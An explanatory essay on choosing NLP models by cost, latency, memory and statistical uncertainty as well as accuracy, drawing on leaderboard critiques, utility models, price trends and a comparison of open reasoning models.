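# Choosing NLP models on more than accuracy: what accuracy-only evaluations leave out and what they should report

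## Benchmarks, leaderboards and the choice a practitioner faces

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, including translating text, summarising it, answering questions and sorting text into categories. Most current NLP systems use language models, which are neural networks that have learned patterns from very large collections of text. Anyone can download thousands of these models or pay per request to use one, so researchers and companies need a way to compare them. They usually do this with a benchmark, which consists of a task, a fixed set of examples with known answers, and a rule for scoring a model's answers.

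### From test set to ranking

The test set is the set of examples used to score a model. The model must not have seen them in training, since otherwise a good score might reflect only memorization. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples the model gets right. A model that puts 930 of 1,000 customer messages in the right category has an accuracy of 93 percent.

Accuracy counts every item alike, and that causes trouble when some categories are rare. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 messages are routine and 50 report a stolen account. A program that labels everything "routine" is 95 percent accurate and finds no thefts. Researchers therefore often score each category separately, using two quantities. Precision is the share of the messages placed in a category that really belong there. Recall is the share of the messages belonging to a category that the model placed there. F1 combines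 them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The program that labels every message routine has an F1 of about 0.97 on routine messages and, by convention, 0 on thefts. Its macro F1 is therefore about 0.49, which is a much better measure of its usefulness. People also use "accuracy" loosely to mean any score of answer quality, including F1.

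A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their score on a shared test set. The best-known historical example in NLP is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which Alex Wang and colleagues released in 2018. It had nine English tasks, including judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. Developers submitted their models' answers, and the site ranked the entries by their average score across the tasks. A nine-point gain on one task therefore raised the average by only one point, even if that task was the only one a reader cared about. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) write that leaderboards of this type rank models by average accuracy, F1 or exact match (the share of answers identical to a reference answer). They argue that such a ranking can be a poor proxy for a model's value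 to the people who run it.

The tasks have become much harder since then, but the basic method is the same. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial and open models, computed its Intelligence Index in November 2026. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). In one evaluation, a model works at a computer's command line and a suite of tests checks the result; another consists of 1,000 difficult questions. Most of the scoring uses a stricter form of accuracy, the share of tasks a model completes correctly at the first attempt, but the largest knowledge-work test uses head-to-head comparisons, and a test of factual recall also penalises invented answers. The index excludes cost and speed, though Artificial Analysis (2026) has published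 the average cost and time per task alongside it since June 2026.

None of those nine evaluations consists of sorting short texts into fixed categories, which is one of the most common ways companies use language models. MTEB comes closer. It is an ongoing leaderboard for models that turn a text into a list of numbers for other software to use.

### A million support messages a month

Suppose a company receives a million support messages a month and uses software to send each one to the right team. Customers write about bills, late parcels, lost passwords and, occasionally, a stolen account. On average, one message arrives every 2.6 seconds. If they all arrive during 22 eight-hour working days, the average is about 1.6 a second, with higher peaks. A model that is one percentage point more accurate sends 10,000 more messages a month to the right team.

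The company could fine-tune an encoder. An encoder, such as BERT or its relative RoBERTa, reads a text in one pass and outputs a label or a vector instead of writing text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on labelled examples of one task, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in its original training. Somebody has to read the example messages, usually hundreds or thousands of them, and label each with the right category. Encoders are small by current standards, so one graphics processor (GPU) is enough to train one. The company pays for the machine, the labelling, and the engineer who looks after both, but it pays no fee per message.

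It could instead fine-tune a larger open model, such as one from the Llama or Mistral families. These are text-writing models with billions of weights that anyone may download. Staff would label messages just as they would for an encoder. Training takes longer and needs a GPU with more memory, but it does not require a data centre. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (2025) compared both kinds of model, along with older statistical methods, on one desktop machine with a 24-gigabyte GPU. It used macro F1 because the categories were uneven in size. On a dataset named DBLP, BERT scored 81.7 and Llama 3.1 scored 87.8. On a dataset of books, they scored 89.5 and 93.0. A linear support vector machine, a method from the 1990s that needs no GPU, scored 79.7 on DBLP, only two points below BERT, and 84.5 on the books.

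Finally, the company could prompt a hosted model. Prompting means giving a model written instructions, sometimes with examples, and leaving its weights unchanged. An employee describes the categories in a page of text, and the company's software sends that page with each message to a provider, whose computers return a category. The company needs no GPU or labelled training data, but it still needs a labelled test set to measure how often the answers are right. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and they charge for the instructions again with every message, sometimes at a discount.

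*SESR-Eval* (2025) recorded what hosted models cost on a comparable task, deciding from titles and abstracts whether 34,528 research papers belonged in a literature review. The most expensive model, o3-mini, cost about $881 in total, or 2.6 cents a paper. GPT-4.1 mini performed on par with more expensive models at roughly 0.15 cents a paper. For a million items a month, that is about $25,500 with o3-mini and $1,500 with GPT-4.1 mini. The seventeenfold difference is more useful than either total. The totals aren't forecasts for the company, because they use 2025 prices and a support message is often shorter than an abstract.

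Accuracy also leaves out how a model behaves once it is running, for which engineers have three basic measures:

- **Latency** is the time from sending a request to receiving the answer. It varies from request to request, so careful reports give percentiles: p50, p95 and p99 are the latencies that 50, 95 and 99 percent of requests stay within.
- **Throughput** is the number of requests or tokens a system handles per second. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026), a comparison of search systems, gives it in queries per second next to all three latency percentiles.
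- **Memory** is the space, chiefly on the GPU, that a model and its intermediate results occupy while it runs. It largely decides which machines can run the model at all.

Models with similar scores can differ greatly in speed. *Large Language Models For Text Classification* (2025) plotted F1 against the time each model took to deliver its results. On a set of true and fake news stories, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored best, at about 95 percent, and took around 1,500 seconds. RoBERTa scored 93 percent in 4 seconds, and two pre-neural methods passed 88 percent in less than one second. On a set of employee reviews, GPT-4 Turbo scored best, at about 88 percent, and took over 2,500 seconds, while a Mistral model did slightly worse in under 300 seconds. All these models are old by now, and the exact ratios will have changed. A leaderboard sorted by F1 would have put Llama 3 two points above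 RoBERTa on the news stories without showing that it took some 375 times as long. For the support company, that delay matters if a customer is waiting in a chat window, but not if messages sit in a queue for an hour before anyone opens them, provided the system keeps up with the volume.

### How far accuracy dominates what is published

Practitioners who look for such figures in the research literature will often find only accuracy. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) give the most direct count in *Square One Bias in NLP*. They read the 461 papers presented as talks at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the field's main conferences, and coded each for contributions beyond the standard experiment, in which a researcher trains a model on English data and tries to raise its accuracy.

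Their coding rules covered four kinds of contribution. A paper counted towards efficiency if it analysed memory, speed or computational complexity. It counted towards fairness if it improved fairness in a particular setting or analysed a method's bias, and towards interpretability if it interpreted or explained a model's predictions. To count towards multilinguality, it had to evaluate on three languages, or four for machine translation, where two are the norm. Each label required a practical contribution with results along that dimension, so stating an aim in the introduction was not enough.

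By these rules, 56.6 percent of the papers contributed to none of the four. The table gives the percentages for the whole sample and for some of the conference's subject areas.

| Area | Papers | Accuracy or F1 only | Efficiency | Several languages | Interpretability | Fairness | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All talks | 461 | 38.8 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 11.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Machine learning for NLP | 42 | 40.5 | 50.0 | 19.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
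| Information extraction | 36 | 91.7 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| NLP applications | 30 | 43.3 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment analysis | 18 | 72.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Summarisation | 12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

The 38.8 percent in the top row understates how far answer quality dominates. Summarisation has its own quality scores, such as overlap with a human-written summary, so none of its papers relied on accuracy or F1 alone, but none contributed to efficiency either. Of the 18 papers on sentiment analysis, the area closest to sorting support messages, two contributed to efficiency. The efficiency figure may be lower because the 2021 ACL meeting had no track for efficient models, while some other conferences that year did.

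The focus on accuracy starts in introductory NLP courses. Ruder and colleagues also asked teachers of these courses about the first experiment they set their students, and more than three quarters of the 71 who replied had told the students to optimise for accuracy or F1.

This count covers papers written before most people had prompted a language model. Nobody seems to have repeated it for 2025 or 2026, but several newer surveys examine some of the same questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for large language models. Of these, 81.3 percent used exact match as a score, and 40.7 percent used it as the only score. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader could not tell whether a lead was real or due to chance. The review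 cannot show how often researchers measure speed, because it excluded articles that dealt solely with inference speed or energy use.

Applied work shows a similar pattern. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) surveyed 421 studies, published from 2015 to 2026, that used NLP on students' evaluations of their teachers, a task much like reading customer messages. Accuracy appeared in 56.3 percent of the studies, and precision, recall and F1 each appeared in a little under half. Only 42 studies, a tenth of the total, reported accuracy alone, which suggests that applied researchers have largely learned to report other quality scores alongside it. But precision and recall also describe only the answers, not the resources needed to produce them.

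Hardware reporting has improved. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, searched 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences for mentions of GPUs. The share that named an identifiable GPU model rose from about 30 percent in 2020 to 57 percent in 2025, and the share that also gave the number of GPUs rose from about 15 to 49 percent. These details help a reader who wants to repeat an experiment more than they help the support company, which can't work out from a GPU's name how long one message takes to process or what a month of messages costs.

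Conference rules partly explain what authors disclose. Authors who submit to the main ACL conferences fill in a Responsible NLP Checklist. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the answers for 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a sister conference. One item covers the number of parameters, the computing budget and the computing infrastructure. Authors answered "yes" to items of this sort more often than to those on risks or human participants, although the sections they cited as evidence sometimes did not address the question. The checklist has no item on latency or on the memory a model needs in use. Benchmarks seldom report cost either, according to *GardenBench* (2026), whose developers measured dollars and seconds per test because many people choosing a model for everyday work have a limited budget.

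## Why ranking by accuracy alone misjudges usefulness

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the most accurate model often isn't the best one to use, which is why missing figures on speed and cost matter. Their argument uses the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product, expressed as a number. Someone who gives two apples a utility of 10 and an orange a utility of 8 prefers the apples, and the numbers also show by how much.

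### Two utility functions

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat both practitioners and leaderboards as consumers of models. They admit that this is an unorthodox way to describe a leaderboard, but it lets them compare what a ranking favours with what a user needs. For a model m, the leaderboard's utility depends only on the model's place:

U_leaderboard(m) = f(rank of m)

rank of m = 1 + the number of entries with a higher accuracy than m

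The function f never increases as a model moves down the list. A practitioner's utility has more inputs:

U_practitioner(m) = g(a, r, c₁, c₂, …, cₖ)

Here a is accuracy, r is robustness (how well the model copes with inputs unlike the test set), and each c is a cost, such as response time, memory or money. With everything else fixed, utility g never falls when a or r rises and never rises when a cost rises. Nobody knows the exact shape of g, and it differs between users. One team may prefer BERT-Large with 95 percent accuracy on some task, while another prefers the smaller BERT-Base with 90 percent. The argument relies only on the direction of each input's effect on g, so it doesn't depend on a particular user's preferences.

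### Where the two functions part

On a leaderboard, a model's utility rises only when it passes a competitor. Suppose the support company's model is 85 percent accurate and its nearest rivals score 81 and 92. Raising its accuracy to 91 percent would send 60,000 more messages a month to the right team but leave its rank unchanged. A later gain from 91.9 to 92.1 percent would send only 2,000 more messages a month to the right team but move the model into first place. A model's utility to practitioners can also jump at a threshold, for instance when a contract requires 90 percent accuracy, but that threshold depends on their needs rather than a competitor's score.

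Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of three models for one task. A simple model that counts short word sequences has 78 percent accuracy, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) has 81, and a BERT-based model has 92. Some practitioners would gladly use a light model with about 85 percent accuracy, but according to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build one.

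Taken literally, the example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a model at 85 percent would come second on a leaderboard with only those three entries. The conclusion holds if credit goes mainly to the winner, or if other entries already fill the range between 85 and 92 percent. Most entries on the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, were indeed large models that scored above 85 percent. A small model would also have gained no advantage over a large one with the same score, so the example depends as much on the leaderboard ignoring model size as on the steps.

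Ranking models by accuracy ignores the resources needed to make each prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) give the example of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and achieved the best results on several tasks. Its size kept researchers from fully reproducing it, and OpenAI restricted access to the hosted version, so it could top a leaderboard and still be of no use to many practitioners. The SNLI leaderboard listed each model's size but did not use it in the ranking.

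An accuracy ranking also leaves out robustness. Two models with the same test score rank equally even if one does much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text or for one group of customers.

### When the accuracy order is safe

Ranking by accuracy alone is safe in one case, when model A is more accurate than model B and no worse on anything else a particular user values. Replacing B's properties with A's one at a time can never lower g, so A's utility for that user is at least as high as B's.

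Suppose model A is more accurate than model B, but B is better in another respect, such as answering 0.2 seconds sooner. A user who values time enough will rightly prefer B, while others may still prefer A because its extra correct answers matter more to them than the delay. The accuracy ranking may be right, but nobody can tell without the other figures and some idea of how much they matter to the user.

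Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put those values in dollars. In their simplest version, the utility of one request is

U = −(C + λ_L × L + λ_E × E)

C is the money spent on the request and L is the latency in seconds. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average over many requests is the error rate. λ_L is what the user would pay to save one second, and λ_E is what the user would pay to avoid one mistake. A hospital that uses a model to write medical notes might pay more than $100 to avoid a mistake and about $1 to save a minute. A web shop might pay about $1 to avoid a mistake in its search results, but it loses customers with every extra tenth of a second of delay.

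A user can estimate the price of a mistake from records. To do this for medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson assume that 100,000 diagnoses contain about 1,000 errors and lead to one malpractice suit, that two thirds of such suits stem from a genuine error, and that a suit costs $500,000. Two thirds of $500,000, divided by 1,000 errors, is about $333 per error. This figure includes only the cost of lawsuits, so a hospital that also counted the harm to patients would use a much higher one.

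The following example applies the formula to three invented models and two users. The fee per message covers reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100. It uses the prices that *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists for GPT-6 Luna (small), GPT-6.1 Sol (medium) and GPT-6 Astra (large), without discounts for repeated instructions. The accuracies and latencies are made up and do not describe those products.

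The support company's messages wait in a queue, so latency costs it nothing. Each misdirected message takes a minute of staff time, worth 50 cents. The other user is a shop that sorts search queries into departments while the customer waits. A wrong guess costs the shop 5 cents, because most customers retype the query, but each second of waiting costs it a cent in lost sales.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
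|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Latency | 0.3 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| Fees per 1,000 messages | $0.15 | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Total cost to the support company per 1,000 | $45.15 | **$33.00** | $40.00 |
| Total cost to the shop per 1,000 | **$7.65** | $16.00 | $47.50 |

The large model would top a leaderboard, but neither the support company nor the shop should choose it. For the support company, it makes ten fewer mistakes per 1,000 messages than the medium model, which saves $5 of staff time but adds $12 in fees. It becomes the better choice only if a mistake costs the company more than $1.20. For the shop, ranking the models by usefulness reverses their ranking by accuracy.

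The best way to use a model can also depend on whether the user needs to save money or time. One way to improve accuracy is majority voting, where software asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Five votes cost about five times as much as one, but as *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) points out, running them in parallel takes roughly as long as running one. Voting is therefore much more attractive to a user who is short of time than to one who is short of money.

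### Which models get built, and a leaderboard for each user

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky are concerned with developers as well as users. If developers get recognition for a high rank but not for efficiency, they have a reason to add parameters to gain another half point of accuracy. Practitioners then have many models with near-record accuracy to choose from but few lightweight ones. Teams with small budgets also lose out, because they can't afford to train the most accurate model and get no credit for an efficient one.

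They propose that leaderboards require developers to report training time, model size, latency and energy efficiency, because users differ and no single ranking can suit them all. A reader could then set a weight for each measure, exclude models above a certain size, and see a new ranking. A team without much computing power could compete on efficiency, and a simple method might attract users despite a lower score. Dynaboard, a leaderboard launched in 2021, implemented the idea as a score with adjustable weights.

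Deciding what the weights should be is harder than adjusting them with a slider. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking users what they would pay per 1,000 requests for a classifier with a latency of 200 milliseconds, and how much more they would pay to reduce it to 100. The second answer is an estimate of λ_L, the weight on latency. Another option is to infer the weights from the models people use, an approach economists call revealed preference. But usage data are seldom public, and people may choose a model without knowing the alternatives.

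According to Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the spending-management company Ramp, the businesses that use AI most are also slowing their spending the most (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Kharazian adds that a fairly cheap model can do a lot of work. This fits the view that many users don't need the top model, but spending also slows when the top model itself gets cheaper, so we can't tell from the data how many users switched to a cheaper one.

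Interviews give more direct evidence that people want cost figures. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. Seven wanted leaderboards to show costs, the most requested missing feature. Seven also said they choose models mainly through other people's recommendations, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. For users like these, a bad ranking may do less damage than Ethayarajh and Jurafsky feared, although the recommendations may rest on rankings. The sample is small and was recruited through one university's computer science department and personal contacts.

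### Objections

Developers have built efficient models without any reward from leaderboards. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, is 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster and keeps 97 percent of BERT's language understanding. ELECTRA, a related model, performs comparably on GLUE and can train several hundred times faster. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky discuss both models and respond that practitioners' needs do give developers a reason to build efficient models, but that leaderboards add no further incentive, and that more developers would take an interest if they did.

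The objection is stronger now than it was in 2020, because companies that sell access to models compete openly on price. But the way they compete supports the case for disclosure, because a seller whose customers can see both quality and cost has a reason to improve both. When OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent in July 2026, it published a chart of model quality against cost per task. Woolf notes that at the old price, Luna would have lost to a Chinese rival, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on that chart.

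A second objection is that a single score is easy to understand and helps a field work towards a common goal. Sadeghi and colleagues credit GLUE and the image benchmark ImageNet with focusing researchers' efforts this way, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also call the leaderboard approach remarkably successful. Adjustable weights also have a drawback, because a developer can look for the weights that put its own model first. But a leaderboard can include more columns and keep its accuracy ranking, so researchers can still compete for the top place while practitioners sort the same table by latency.

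A single score is also less informative than it looks. The Arena leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481 in March 2026. On the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between the first and fourth of these means the first would win about 53 percent of the votes between them. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that Arena rankings varied substantially between categories of prompt, with sharp differences in mathematics and data processing. It offers an interface where users can change the emphasis and see how the ranking changes.

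Zellinger and Thomson use the same kind of utility function but raise a more serious difficulty. They tested six models on hard mathematics questions, comparing reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, with models that answer more directly. When response time didn't count, the reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. They conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, because its fees are small compared with the damage its errors could do.

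This rule works well for difficult tasks where mistakes are expensive. It is less useful for sorting short texts, where the best models may differ by only a point or two, so the extra fees prevent few mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson's results also depend heavily on the user. When they priced waiting at $10 a minute, the reasoning models paid off only if a mistake cost more than $10, a thousand times the earlier threshold.

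### Do falling prices make cost irrelevant?

The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen very fast. If this continues, a model that is expensive now will soon be cheap, but a model that can't do the task will still be useless. On this view, developers and practitioners should focus on capability and let the market bring down prices.

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI produced some of the highest estimates of how fast model prices are falling. For each of several benchmark scores, its researchers tracked the cheapest model that could match it. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 percent on a set of very hard science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, the model Phi 4 scored 53 percent and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Across six benchmarks, the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

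Prices per token can exaggerate the savings, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For the science questions, they estimated a 5.3-fold fall, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For a benchmark of software repairs, they had too little data to be sure that the cost had fallen at all. They attribute about a threefold fall per year to more efficient algorithms, and the rest to better hardware and competition.

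Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same rough range of 5 to 10 and describes the group's earlier estimate as less than ideal evidence. For example, in April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. In December a newer model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI also warns that the decline may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones. Such models tend to be more brittle in other uses.

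Prices kept falling in 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts the cost per task of GPT-5.6 Luna, after its price cut, at about 6 percent of what comparable models had cost a year earlier. In Woolf's price list, a million input tokens cost $1 with Luna in June and 10 cents with its successor in September. The average price businesses pay has fallen more slowly. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by October, one index had fallen 54 percent from its May peak and another had fallen 48 percent from its February peak. Both indexes also fall when customers move to cheaper models, so neither tracks the price of a fixed level of ability.

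The cost of reaching a fixed score is falling, as the objection says, but the cost of reaching the best score is rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-holding model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. If computation gets ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the bill still grows tenfold. A team that always uses the top model therefore does not get the savings. The cost of a fixed score also fell unevenly, by about 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores on the science questions but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

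Token prices have fallen, but they still differ widely between models on sale at the same time. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) records a 600-fold fall between GPT-3 in 2020 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. In the same data, input prices range from 1 cent to $150 per million tokens, a 15,000-fold difference. Falling token prices also don't help everyone equally. Companies that rent GPUs to run their own models faced rising rents during 2026, according to Phillips.

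Some customers evidently value speed enough for OpenAI to charge extra for it. In July 2026, the company began selling a faster version of its larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same answer quality and up to 2.5 times the speed, at twice the price.

A tenfold cut in all fees would change only one of the two choices in the worked example. The support company's total cost per 1,000 messages would be $30.30 with the medium model and $26.50 with the large one, so it should switch to the large model, which is the most accurate. The shop's total would be $7.52 with the small model and $34.00 with the large one. It should stay with the small model, because most of the large model's cost to the shop comes from the three seconds its customers spend waiting.

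## What one accuracy figure hides about a model's errors

The worked example treated accuracies of 94 and 95 percent as exact. A real accuracy figure is an estimate from a limited number of test items, and it depends on the prompt and on the software that extracts the answers from the model's output. Even when the figure is right, two models with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes.

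### Sampling error

If the test items are a random sample of what the model will meet in use, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of items. For 500 items and an accuracy of 76 percent, this gives √(0.76 × 0.24 / 500) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. About 95 percent of such samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the result is 76 percent plus or minus about 3.7 points. Four times as many items would only halve that margin.

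A comparison of two models has a larger margin, because both figures are uncertain:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

By this formula, the support company would need about 4,000 labelled messages before a gap between 94 and 95 percent exceeded the margin of error.

It can do better by testing both models on the same messages and comparing them item by item. Suppose both models are right on 350 of 500 messages and both are wrong on 105. Model A alone is right on 30, and model B alone is right on 15. A scores 76 percent and B scores 73. The formula for separate samples gives a margin of 5.4 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance. But a message that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and the paired formula takes this into account:

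SE_paired = √((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / √n

Here b is the number of items that only A got right, and c is the number that only B got right. The standard error falls to 1.3 points and the margin to 2.6, so the same 3-point gap is now slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

Two models that disagree on only 45 of 500 items are unusually alike. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model. Here, that would mean a margin of about 3.7 points.

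Text-writing models add another source of error, because they may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this variation, but it can't remove the variation that comes from the choice of questions. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50 percent must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison counts as significant. A paired comparison needs 8 points, and a paired comparison of averaged answers needs 2 to 4. (Fine-tuned models have a similar problem, since training the same model twice gives somewhat different scores.)

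Even these margins can be too small. The formulas assume independent items, but a test set may contain ten messages from one customer or five questions about one document. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, standard errors that account for such clusters can be more than three times as large as those that don't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical published standard errors are 40 to 60 percent too small. If so, a reported margin of 3.7 points should be about 6 to 9 points. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the standard error of every score and, for every pair of models, the paired difference with its standard error.

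### Seven open models under one protocol

A recent comparison of open models shows how much these details matter. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families on four benchmarks:

- ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions.
- GSM8K has school arithmetic problems told as short stories.
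- MATH has competition mathematics, of which they used the three easiest levels.
- TruthfulQA has multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions.

Each model answered every question with three styles of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and rules for the answer's format. A chain-of-thought prompt also tells the model to think step by step, and a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt adds worked examples. This gave 84 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, each with 238 questions. Manik and Wang then repeated the test with 500 questions per combination, except on MATH, which had only 238 questions at the chosen levels.

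Each model ran on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and handled one request at a time. The overall score weights GSM8K at 40 percent, MATH at 30, ARC at 20 and TruthfulQA at 10. The table shows some of the results for 238 questions, with all scores in percent.

| Model and prompt | Overall | ARC | GSM8K | MATH | TruthfulQA | Latency | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, zero-shot | 77.6 | 94.5 | 79.4 | 69.3 | 61.8 | 7.4 s | 48.1 GB |
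| Gemma-4-E4B, few-shot | 75.8 | 89.1 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 71.4 | 3.8 s | 14.9 GB |
| Gemma-4-E2B, chain-of-thought | 65.3 | 76.9 | 68.5 | 58.0 | 51.7 | 4.5 s | 9.5 GB |
| Qwen3-8B, few-shot | 63.8 | 52.5 | 81.9 | 63.9 | 13.9 | 7.2 s | 15.3 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, few-shot | 62.3 | 48.7 | 80.7 | 61.3 | 19.3 | 15 s | 57.6 GB |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, zero-shot | 9.8 | 30.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 9.7 | 9.6 s | 27.3 GB |

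The top two models are 1.8 points apart. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Manik and Wang ran 20,000 trials, each time randomly swapping the two models' results on individual questions. A gap at least as large appeared in 21 percent of trials (p = 0.21), so the lead is weak evidence that the larger model is better. Correcting for seven such comparisons raised p to 0.85.

On all 500 questions, the larger model scored 76.5 and the smaller one 74.9. The larger model also won 926 of 1,000 random draws of 238 questions from the 500. These draws overlap heavily and all contain the same MATH questions, so they show that the ranking is stable within this test set but not whether it would hold on new questions.

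The top model's lead also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. When all four count equally, at 238 questions each, the top two models tie with 726 right answers out of 952.

The larger model's lead is uncertain, and it has twice the latency and needs three times the memory. Gemma-4-E4B has the best score among configurations that fit in 16 gigabytes, and even in 48, because the larger model needs slightly more than that. The difference in latency is greatest on ARC, where the zero-shot prompt asks for a single letter, much as the support company needs only a category. On 500 questions, the larger model got 92.2 percent right and took 3.4 seconds per question, while the smaller one got 90.6 percent right and took 0.19 seconds. These times are for one GPU handling one request at a time and will differ on other set-ups.

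### The prompt and the answer reader

Gemma-4-26B-A4B comes first only with the zero-shot prompt. Its overall score falls to 72.4 with chain-of-thought and 69.9 with few-shot examples, and Gemma-4-E4B leads under both prompts. The rest of the ranking changes little, but individual results can change a lot. On MATH, switching from the zero-shot prompt to few-shot examples raises Qwen3-8B's score from 21.8 to 63.9 percent and lowers Gemma-4-26B-A4B's from 69.3 to 57.1 percent.

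A prompt that helps one model can therefore harm another. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) found the same in intent classification, which sorts messages by what the writer wants. One change to the instructions raised accuracy by 4.6 points on one deployed model, lowered it by 3.4 on a second and had no effect on a third. Each repeat of the test used only 72 model calls, so part of these differences may be noise.

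Scoring software can also mark a correct answer wrong because it fails to find the answer in the model's response. Manik and Wang's strict scoring accepted answers only in the requested format, and it gave Phi-4-Reasoning 30.3 percent on ARC with the zero-shot prompt. A more lenient program, which searched the whole response for a likely answer, gave it 84.9 percent. On GSM8K, the model scored 4.2 percent under strict scoring and 45.4 percent under lenient scoring, and the strict program could not find a final answer in 96 percent of the responses.

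Manik and Wang attribute these failures to a mismatch between the model and the shared test software. The timings suggest a more specific cause, that Phi-4-Reasoning nearly always ran out of tokens before it finished. Manik and Wang limited responses to 256 tokens on ARC, 512 on GSM8K and 1,024 on MATH, and the model took about 4.9, 9.7 and 19.3 seconds respectively, so its time doubled whenever the limit doubled. A user who allowed longer responses might get much better answers, but would wait longer for them.

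To measure the effect of format, Manik and Wang gave four of the models the same 500 ARC questions with two versions of a chain-of-thought prompt. Average accuracy was 57.9 percent when the prompt required a single letter with no explanation, and 89.3 percent when it allowed up to four short steps of reasoning followed by a marked final line.

In the version of TruthfulQA that Manik and Wang first used, the right answer was option A for all 500 questions, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored 100 percent. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 100 percent with few-shot examples, and all the Qwen and Phi models scored above 94, while the Gemma models scored between 52 and 82. Manik and Wang then shuffled the options, corrected the prompt and the way they extracted answers, and ran the test again. This time Phi-4-Reasoning scored 0.6 percent, while always answering "A" would have scored 23.8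 percent.

The model had probably not learned to prefer A. In the corrected test, the software found no readable answer in 98 percent of the model's few-shot responses, so the original software may have picked up a stray A from unfinished text. The model's original ARC scores fit this explanation, since they were close to the score it would get by giving the same letter for every four-option question.

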